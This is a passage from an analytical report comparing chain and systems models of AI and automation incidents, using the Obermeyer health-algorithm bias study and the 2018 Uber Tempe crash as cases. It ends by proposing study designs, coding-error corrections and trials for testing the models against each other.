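- Consider other roles for the algorithm, such as advising doctors or auditing their decisions.

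They warn that putting a doctor in charge would help only if the doctor did not have the same bias as the algorithm.

### Checking the analysis against the original study

Walsh and Schulker give no sources for their explanations of why each controller acted as it did. Some can be checked against the study that uncovered the problem, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019). Unusually for outside researchers, they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the target it predicted and the patients' later health records. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

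At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3 percent more than white patients, who had 3.8. Yet the algorithm predicted costs well, as it was designed to do, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients faced more barriers to getting care. The algorithm's cost predictions therefore understated Black patients' need relative to white patients'.

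Obermeyer and colleagues also simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The swaps raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The study did not identify anyone who died or was harmed because they missed the program, so the loss in the CAST analysis is a reasonable inference from the disparity.

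The claim that the engineers had no better measure looks wrong. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and counted each patient's active chronic conditions. It could presumably have counted them earlier. Walsh and Schulker themselves recommend chronic conditions as an alternative target.

The CAST analysis also seems to overstate how automatic enrollment was. Obermeyer and colleagues report that the program automatically *identified* patients above the 97th percentile for enrollment. About 3 percent of patients score that high by definition, but only 1.3 percent of the sample enrolled, so more than half of those the algorithm picked must have stayed out, whether because of a doctor's decision, the eligibility rules or something else. People had more say over the outcome than the CAST analysis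 implies.

The claim about doctors is better supported. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new predictors and used them to simulate several ways to fill the same number of places.

| How the program fills its places | Black share of those enrolled |
|---|---|
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% |
| At random among patients with similar risk scores | 18.3% |
| Actual enrollment | 19.2% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar risk scores | 26.9% |
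| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% |

Actual enrollment barely differed from a random choice among patients with similar scores, so the doctors corrected very little of the bias. This could be because they trusted the algorithm or because they lacked the right information. The simulations also leave out administrative factors that affected who could enroll.

The fourth row unexpectedly supports the recommendation about the algorithm's role. The hospital could have kept the original scores and still come close to the best result if whoever made the final choice had a good prediction of each patient's health. A human check like this can work well if it adds information the algorithm didn't use.

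### The same incident as a chain

A chain model can describe the incident in five steps:

1. Black patients receive less care than equally sick white patients, so they cost less.
2. Developers train an algorithm to predict cost.
3. The algorithm gives Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients.
4. Health systems offer places in the program to healthier white patients.
5. Sicker Black patients miss the extra care.

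Walsh and Schulker include a three-step version of this chain in their own analysis.

The chain shows, without any control structure, that future cost is a poor substitute for need. Replacing that target is the most direct repair. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this with the manufacturer, keeping the same data and training process but changing the target to a combination of cost and health. Under the original target, Black patients in the manufacturer's data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. The new target cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

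Changing the target is the only one of Walsh and Schulker's four recommendations with this level of evidence behind it, so a hospital that can afford only one should choose it.

This chain still doesn't fit the cascade model well. It starts with unequal access to care, and the developers chose the target before the algorithm existed. The algorithm then predicted that target accurately for both groups. It met its specification, just as the Mars Polar Lander's software met its incomplete requirements. A defender of the cascade model could still call the wrong target a flaw in the algorithm, much as one could blame the lander's software for following those requirements.

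| | Chain | CAST analysis |
|---|---|---|
| What it explains best | How the disparity arose | Why nobody noticed it |
| Main remedy | Predict health as well as, or instead of, cost | Monitor who gets help, and involve people who know the patients |
| What it leaves out | Who could have caught the problem, and how | How much each factor contributed |

The systems remedies matter more once the original fault is fixed. Suppose the manufacturer switches entirely from predicting cost to predicting chronic conditions. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year compared with 4.9) despite being sicker, so more of their illnesses may have gone undiagnosed. The new target could then also underestimate their needs, though probably by less than cost did. Someone following the chain model would have no reason to look for this second fault, because the link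 from cost to need would already be repaired.

A hospital that monitored results might find the second fault if it chose its measure carefully. Walsh and Schulker suggest using chronic conditions both as the algorithm's new target and as the feedback on its results. If undiagnosed illness distorted both, the hospital would see nothing wrong. Similarly, OpenAI's user ratings did not reveal a problem that training on the same ratings had helped create. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared patients' blood pressure and blood tests, which would be a more independent check.

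Both accounts also leave out the wider industry, where predicting cost was standard practice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A manufacturer that switched to predicting illness could have scored worse. In Obermeyer and colleagues' tests, the patients ranked highest by a cost predictor accounted for 16.5 percent of all costs, compared with 12.1 percent for those ranked highest by a predictor of chronic conditions. A CAST control structure can include an industry body, but Walsh and Schulker limited theirs to the health system.

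### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

Walsh and Schulker could only suggest why the administrators approved the algorithm. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, had interviews, company records, video and data from the car when it investigated a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. It published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

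On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself with one operator aboard killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labeled her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

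The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard so that it wouldn't react to false alarms. In the meantime, Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

A chain analysis also leads to an effective repair here. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which identified the pedestrian correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

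But the software was still in development, and the NTSB considered errors and failures a normal part of that process. Uber also trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, which the software did not treat as a pedestrian's likely goal. Uber therefore had good reason to expect the error, so by the rule applied to the earlier cases it was not the origin, and the important question was whether anything would catch it.

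| Controller | Action or omission | Relevant information |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Delayed hard braking for one second | It had discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions |
| Operator | Looked at a phone | The car gave no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Supervisors | Rarely checked how operators behaved | Video from inside the cars was available |
| Uber's managers | Removed the second operator and disabled Volvo's emergency braking | They had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager |
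| State of Arizona | Required no application for tests with a person in the car | It did not review how Uber planned to manage the risks |
| Federal road safety regulator | Left safety reports voluntary | It did not publish evaluations of the reports it received |

Drawing the structure exposes a gap between the top two rows. The operator was the backup for the software, but the car gave no signal when the software began to delay braking. In a list of events, the delay and the operator's distraction could appear as separate problems. A signal at that point would probably not have prevented this crash, since the operator looked up a second before impact and that was already too late. It might well matter in a crash that developed more slowly.

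The structure also shows how several understandable decisions combined. Uber disabled Volvo's braking system because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the car could not choose between conflicting brake commands. It removed the second operator about five months before the crash, after a new tablet had made it easier to record unusual events. With one operator per car, it could run more cars. Each decision removed a backup and left more to the one remaining operator. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, suggested in a separate statement that success had made both the company and the operator complacent. If so, the software's good results helped weaken its supervision, a kind of feedback that the cascade model leaves out.

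### Probable cause and the systems analyses

The NTSB's statement of probable cause nevertheless begins with the operator, who failed to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributes all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also lists the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing. It does not list the software's failure to recognize a pedestrian as a cause.

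The NTSB's probable cause focuses on the operator's phone use, but none of its six recommendations is about punishing or replacing operators. Two are for the federal regulator, two for Arizona, one for an association of state vehicle administrators and one for Uber, which the NTSB advised to finish setting up a safety management system.

In *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, Appicharla (2024) starts further from the operator, combining Reason's Swiss cheese model with the Management Oversight and Risk Tree method to look for latent failures at every level that controlled the car. These include decision-making biases such as "techno-solutionism", the habit of treating a problem as purely technical and ignoring its social setting. Appicharla also argues that British standards for testing automated vehicles give too little attention to organizational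 factors.

Appicharla and the NTSB agree more on remedies than on causes. Appicharla notes that the NTSB's recommendations implicitly follow Jens Rasmussen's multilevel framework, and cites a 2022 study by Read and colleagues that applied the related AcciMap method to crashes of automated vehicles. This agreement is weak confirmation because, as Appicharla acknowledges, an accident study depends mainly on the official report, so a later analyst is largely rearranging evidence that the NTSB collected.

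### Do analysts find organizational causes because they look for them?

A skeptic could argue that systems analysts were always going to blame the organization, because an analyst with an entry for "administrators" will probably find something to put in it. The analysis of Incident 124 is open to this criticism. It explains the administrators' and engineers' decisions without evidence from any of them, and the original study contradicts one of those explanations.

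Some researchers have called for a better balance of attention between organizational failures and front-line errors. Appicharla appears to count this call among the latent factors that lead to accidents. That is a poor answer to the skeptic, because no evidence could count against an approach that treats disagreement with it as another cause of accidents.

Chain analysts tend to do the opposite and stop at the mistake nearest the harm. Settling a disagreement between the two requires evidence that doesn't depend on either method.

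The NTSB has such evidence, and it does not depend on systems theory. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones, and it fired nine of them. Uber therefore knew about the problem while it was moving to a single operator per car. Yet its supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and usually did so only after somebody reported a possible violation.

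The investigators also ruled out some causes, including fatigue, the operator's training and the car's mechanical condition. This matters because not every organizational failing contributes to an accident. Uber, for example, broke its own rules by never testing the operator for drugs, even after the crash, but the NTSB found that impairment of the operator played no part. The NTSB still cited the lack of testing as evidence of a poor safety culture. That inference is less convincing, because the term is so broad that almost any lapse could count as evidence.

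A stricter test is whether changing one organizational decision would have prevented the crash. The evidence is strongest for the decision about Volvo's braking system. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British group, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

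A second operator in the passenger seat might have seen the pedestrian or objected to the phone, but could also have grown complacent, and the benefit remains untested. The value of reviewing videos is even less certain, because nobody has established that this operator used a phone on earlier drives.

Arizona's part in the crash is the most speculative. A state panel might have insisted on a second operator or on keeping Volvo's automatic braking active, or it might have approved the tests as they were. At each level further from the car, the claim that a different decision would have saved the pedestrian depends on more guesses about what other people would have done.

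The organizational factors also don't explain why the crash happened that night. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times without a crash. Uber's decisions explain why there were so few safeguards to stop a software error from killing someone, but the timing depended on a pedestrian stepping into the road as the operator looked down.

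## How could the two models be tested against each other?

The NTSB and Appicharla studied much the same evidence about the Uber crash in Tempe but gave different accounts of its causes. More evidence might not resolve the disagreement, because people can agree on every event in an accident and still disagree about which account explains it better. A test of the cascade model against a systems model therefore has to start by defining what makes one explanation better than another.

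### What would make one explanation better?

The two models could be compared on how many of the known causes they cover, whether they lead different analysts to the same answer, whether they predict new incidents, and whether they point to remedies that work. Success on one of these tests is weak evidence, because a poor model can do well on any one of them.

| Criterion | How to measure it | How a poor model could still do well |
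|---|---|---|
| Covers known causes | Compare its findings with an expert investigation | By listing every cause anyone can think of |
| Produces agreement | Give several analysts the same file | By always blaming the AI model |
| Predicts new incidents | Compare forecasts with later events | By making hundreds of forecasts |
| Points to remedies that work | Count later harm with and without the remedy | By recommending that everyone stop using the system |

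Remedies matter most, since the purpose of an investigation is to prevent further harm, but they also take the longest to test.

The choice of criteria can decide in advance which model wins. The textbook chapter *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* describes a survey in which the accident researcher Benner found 14 accident models and 17 investigation methods in use at US agencies. Benner scored them against lists of criteria and admitted that the scores probably contained some bias. The models that treated accidents as processes did best, and Benner's own methods drew on two of those models. One criterion required a model to avoid the idea of causes, which would have ruled out the cascade model before anyone looked at an incident.

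A comparison based on the Uber crash has a similar weakness. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight methods to the crash, including fault trees, HFACS, AcciMap and CAST, and recommended AcciMap. They rated the methods themselves and took two of their four sets of criteria from Jens Rasmussen, who created AcciMap. They acknowledge that AcciMap's good score on his principles is perhaps unsurprising.

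Asking other people to do the rating doesn't fully solve the problem. In a study by Munson, which the same textbook chapter describes, five experienced wildland firefighters rated three analyses of a canyon fire. A method that plots events in sequence scored 52 points out of 60, a fault tree scored 51, and an analysis of safety barriers scored 42. The firefighters judged qualities such as realism and consistency, so their ratings could not show whether any of the analyses had found the right causes.

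### Could an incident ever contradict a systems model?

The most serious objection to STAMP is that it can explain any accident. A 2021 outage at Google illustrates the problem. Google had a program that reduced the computing quota of any internal service that consistently used less than its share. The program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, so it calculated a much smaller quota. It waited several weeks before making the cut, to give people time to intervene, but nobody received a notice, and the cut caused a significant outage.

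If STAMP fits every version of an incident, its fit with the true version is no evidence for it. Google's engineers convincingly explain this incident as a failure of control caused by wrong and missing feedback. But if the notice had gone out and the engineers had ignored it, an analyst using STAMP could say that they had a wrong picture of the system. If they had tried to cancel the cut and the program had never received the command, the analyst could blame the path between the engineers and the program. Even a flood in the data center would fit, because Google's description of STAMP includes outside disturbances.

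STAMP's defenders can reply that it is a framework for investigation, was never meant to predict any one incident, and should be judged by whether it helps people find problems they would otherwise miss. They can add that individual analyses make claims that could be wrong. Google's analysis implies that a notice to the right engineer would probably have prevented the outage, and engineers could test that by sending notices of harmless trial cuts to see whether anyone responds. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures from the same sources, and they defend the systems methods as a way to make such judgments open to checking.

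This reply is fair, but if no incident can count against the framework, the many accidents that analysts have successfully described with it can't count in its favor either. Chain models in general have the same problem. The cascade model avoids it only because it makes specific claims about where failures start and how they spread.

A fair test therefore needs equally specific claims from the systems side. Google claims, for example, that accidents in complex systems mostly happen when parts that each work as intended interact badly. A sample of incidents would refute this if most of them involved a part that had clearly broken down or departed from its design, even if an analyst could still draw a control structure for every one.

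### Same accident, different methods

Researchers in other industries have compared STAMP with older methods several times, usually on a single accident. In *Systems-based accident analysis methods* (2012), Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter applied STAMP, AcciMap and HFACS to the drowning of six students and their teacher during a gorge walk at Mangatepopo, New Zealand. Separate analysts used the three methods, so the results could differ because of the analysts as well as the methods. Underwood and Waterson later compared STAMP and AcciMap with a method based on the Swiss cheese model, using a train derailment at Grayrigg, England.

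The Sewol ferry accident in South Korea allows a slightly stronger comparison because two research teams analyzed it with AcciMap and two with STAMP. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared the causes that the four studies identified. The two STAMP studies overlapped by 65 percent and the two AcciMap studies by 38 percent. Between studies that used different methods, the overlap was as low as 8 percent.

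That last figure suggests that the choice of method strongly affects which causes an analyst reports. It doesn't show which method was right, because two lists with little in common could both consist of real causes. STAMP's advantage is also uncertain, since each percentage comes from a single pair of studies. The STAMP studies also made a wider range of recommendations across several levels, while the AcciMap studies concentrated theirs on the system as a whole.

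### Do analysts agree with one another?

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) addressed this question with many more analysts, using the Uber crash as its test case. Thirty people who worked in safety or related fields learned to use CAST, AcciMap and a newer method called AcciNet at a one-day workshop in Queensland, Australia. They then spent an hour analyzing the crash with each method and repeated the analyses about four weeks later.

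The researchers measured agreement with a correlation coefficient that is 1 when two analyses match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. They considered 0.8 a strong correlation.

| Method | Same person, four weeks apart (mean, 30 people) | Different people (median, 10 people) |
|---|---|---|
| CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

None of the methods came close to 0.8, even when analysts were compared with themselves.

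CAST gave the most consistent results between different analysts, but it also gave them an easier task. They sorted 17 contributing factors with CAST, compared with 37 for AcciMap and 35 for AcciNet. With CAST they chose categories from a list, while with AcciMap they also had to draw links between the factors. The comparison between analysts used only ten people, who form 45 distinct pairs.

The real level of agreement is probably lower for all three methods, because the researchers supplied the contributing factors and the finished control structure, and participants did not have to find them. But most participants were new to the methods, and experts might agree more often.

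Researchers testing the cascade model can expect more agreement about the level at which something happened than about whether one harm caused another. The most useful evidence is from AcciMap, where two analysts typically agreed on 57 percent of the system levels they assigned to factors, but a typical analyst reproduced only 27 percent of another's links between factors. The same paper describes an earlier study of a healthcare incident, in which three teams drew 15, 21 and 31 links and identified physical factors more consistently than organizational ones.

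Even if analysts agreed, they could all be making the same mistake. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, compared results from the same three methods with an expert analysis and found that none matched it satisfactorily.

*Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* gives an example of two people who probably both identified management pressure as a cause without enough evidence. A researcher named McElroy and a trained analyst separately classified the causes of an incident in which a helicopter pilot took off from a partly fogged-in airport. They named six kinds of cause between them but agreed on only two. One was management pressure, although the pilot's report gave no explicit sign of it. The chapter suggests that the recent emphasis on organizational causes may lead investigators to find them without enough evidence. It also cites research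 showing that investigators trained in human factors are more likely to find human factors causes.

### Finding hazards before an accident

Methods for finding hazards in advance are easier to compare in an experiment. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with two methods based on chains of events. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each component could fail and follows the consequences forward.

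The participants were 21 engineering and computing students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven. Each group applied each of the three methods to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of possible collisions. This design prevents one strong group or one easy system from deciding the result. The students had to list safety requirements for the software, such as conditions under which a train door must not open.

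| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

Students worked 23 percent longer with STPA than with FMEA but reported 36 percent more requirements, so they took slightly less time per requirement. The extra time was statistically significant, as were the differences in the share of requirements.

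It is less clear whether the extra requirements were valuable. The researchers call the share of requirements "recall", which usually means the share of the right answers that someone finds. But the three averages add up to exactly 100 percent, which suggests that the total was the three groups' lists added together. If so, a group could raise its score by writing a longer list, even if the additions would not make a train safer. The averages also rest on only three group reports per method, all by students with little experience of safety analysis.

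Mylius reports that in a pilot study, two Google engineers applied STPA part-time for five months and found defects in a service. They judged that an earlier analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". In its later article, Google says that each analysis takes engineer-weeks of work and that its teams have found hundreds of scenarios that could lead to trouble. Klein (2025) reports in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* that Google has prevented major incidents with STPA and that the method caught design flaws that traditional methods missed.

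This is good evidence that engineers at a large software company find STPA worth the time, but weaker evidence that STPA works better than the alternatives, because the published accounts do not describe a second team that spent the same five months on another method. Hindsight may also have influenced the pilot's conclusion about past incidents, and Google does not report how many of the hundreds of scenarios would never have happened anyway. The blind analysis of the fertilizer plant was a stricter test because the STPA team knew nothing about the later fire.

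### The missing study of AI incidents

No published study appears to have applied both kinds of model to one sample of AI incidents. Stanton and colleagues come closest, using eight methods that include both chain and systems methods, but they analyzed only one crash. Walsh and Schulker reviewed 100 AI incidents for losses and hazards but did a full CAST analysis of only one.

AI researchers have mostly rejected chain methods by argument rather than by testing them. Carlucci and colleagues considered fault trees and FMEA for their study of loss of control but rejected both, reasoning that a fault tree assumes a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have, and that FMEA examines components one at a time. These are sensible reasons for choosing a method, but they assume much of what a comparison would need to test.

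### Designing a fair test

A fair test would start with incidents that have full investigation files, such as the NTSB's file on the Uber crash, a detailed court judgment or a company's reconstruction from its own logs. Researchers should list all the suitable files they can find and draw a random sample from each type of incident before reading any of them. Otherwise they will probably choose famous cases that illustrate one model. The results would still apply mainly to incidents serious enough for somebody to investigate, which leaves out most scams and everyday errors.

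The sample also needs flaws that caused no harm. In the earlier triage example, 96 percent of the wrong scores that got past every check occurred on busy shifts, compared with only about 7 percent of those that somebody caught. This comparison shows that staffing largely determined which wrong scores got through. To test the cascade model fairly, the sample should also include busy shifts with correct scores, since short staffing may do little damage when there is no error to catch.

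**Predictions.** Supporters of each model should write down what they expect before anyone codes the cases. The table gives a possible set.

| Measurement | Cascade model | Systems model |
|---|---|---|
| First departure from proper operation | In the AI model in more than half of incidents | None in more than half of incidents, because every part worked as designed |
| Difference between harmful and harmless flaws | Mainly the size or type of the model's error | Mainly staffing, checks and feedback |
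| Best predictor of next year's harm | The model's error rate | Whether anyone receives and acts on news of errors |
| Effect of halving the model's errors | Harm falls by half | Harm falls by much less if people start to check less |

In a real plan, the two sides would replace words such as "mainly" and "much less" with numbers. They would also have to accept that some results could count against both of them. For example, both predictions in the first row would fail if most incidents began with a person deliberately misusing an AI model that worked well.

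One team would use the files to date every event, including purchases, staffing decisions and warnings. A different team would assign each event to a level (model, individual, organization or institution) without seeing the dates, so that neither team could arrange the events to fit the model it prefers. A third team would decide which events were departures, excluding wrong outputs within the vendor's stated error rate. Many people would dispute that exclusion, so the researchers should also publish the result with every wrong output counted.

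To compare remedies and forecasts, other analysts would each use chain analysis on some cases and CAST on others, as in the Stuttgart experiment, so that a difference between the methods would not simply reflect who used them. The analysts should have equal training and time, and their backgrounds should be mixed because training affects which causes people find. At least two analysts should apply each method to each case, and the researchers should report how often the analysts agreed before any discussion.

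With 100 cases, two methods and two analysts per method, the study would need 400 analyses. At a week each, that is about eight years of work for one person. Researchers could instead date and code all 100 cases but fully analyze only 25, chosen at random, which would cut the 400 weeks of analysis to 100.

**Forecasts.** Analysts could also study AI systems that have not yet had a known incident, using only documents available before launch. Each would submit the same number of scenarios, perhaps ten per system, ranked by likelihood. Two years later, judges who did not know which method had produced each scenario would count how many had come true. Without the limit, an analyst who listed 300 scenarios and got six right would outscore one who listed ten and got four right, despite giving the company 294 false leads. The judges should also record serious incidents that no analyst predicted.

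### Correcting for coding errors

Full files are scarce, so researchers would probably want to extend the result to a larger sample using ordinary press reports. Coders will make more mistakes with those reports, but researchers can correct for the mistakes if they know the error rate.

Suppose coders read reports on 200 incidents and label 60 of them, or 30 percent, as "model-first", meaning that the first departure occurred in the AI model. Two figures describe the coders' accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of truly model-first incidents that they label correctly, here 0.70. Specificity is the share of all other incidents that they correctly label as beginning elsewhere, here 0.80. The corrected share is then:

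(observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.30 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.50 = 20 percent

Counting the incidents shows why the share falls.

| | Truly model-first | Began elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders say "model-first" | 28 | 32 | 60 |
| Coders say "elsewhere" | 12 | 128 | 140 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The coders miss 12 of the 40 model-first incidents and wrongly label 32 others as model-first. More than half of their "model-first" labels are therefore wrong, even though they label 78 percent of all incidents correctly.

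The correction also makes the result less precise. For a random sample of 200, the observed 30 percent has a margin of error of about 6.4 percentage points. Dividing by 0.50 doubles that to about 12.7, so the 95 percent interval for the corrected share is roughly 7 to 33 percent.

That interval assumes the researchers know both accuracy figures exactly, but they would have to estimate them. They could do this by slipping cases with full investigation files into the set the coders classify. The coders would see only the press reports, and an expert panel would decide the right answers from the full files. If 50 of these cases were model-first and 50 were not, the interval for the corrected share would widen to roughly 0 to 42 percent.

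Specificity has the greater effect in this example because most of the incidents began outside the model. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.75 would reduce the corrected share to 11 percent, and raising it to 0.85 would increase the share to 27 percent. Specificity is also the figure most at risk from thin press coverage, because coders who read nothing about a company's earlier decisions may call an incident model-first.

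Even the wide interval stays below 50 percent, so this result would count against the claim that most incidents begin in the AI model. However, the correction would not always favor the systems model. Coders with the same accuracy would label only 45 percent of incidents as model-first if the true share were 50 percent, and only 70 percent if every incident began in the AI model.

The correction depends on the coders being about as accurate on the other incidents as on the cases used to check them. They may do better on car crashes, where reports tend to describe a sequence of events, than on decisions about welfare or credit. The researchers should therefore check accuracy separately for each major type of incident where they have enough files. The correction cannot account for incidents that nobody reported, so the corrected share describes only those in the archive.

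### Testing the remedies

A remedy can prevent harm even if the explanation behind it is wrong, so the last part of the test has to track what happens after remedies are adopted. Hospitals that use the same triage model could adopt them in a random order. Some would first receive a version of the model that makes half as many errors. Others would keep the old version but add a second nurse and regular reports on patients who deteriorated after a low score. A third group would do both, and the rest would change nothing until later. The researchers should randomize whole hospitals rather than individual patients, because nurses who come to trust a better model may check all their patients less carefully.

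The cascade model predicts that the better version will halve the harm with or without the extra nurse. A systems analyst would expect the result to depend on what the staff do, so the researchers should also record how often nurses accept a wrong score. If harm fell by half and the nurses checked as carefully as before, that would support the cascade model, since a different result would have counted against it.

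Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose one score in 10,000 leads to serious harm and a remedy would halve this rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 460,000 scores with the remedy and as many without it. Nineteen emergency departments that each see 50,000 patients a year could supply them in a year, though differences between hospitals would raise the number needed. Harm to a region's entire emergency service would be far too rare to measure this way, so evidence about institutions would still have to come from close comparisons of individual cases.
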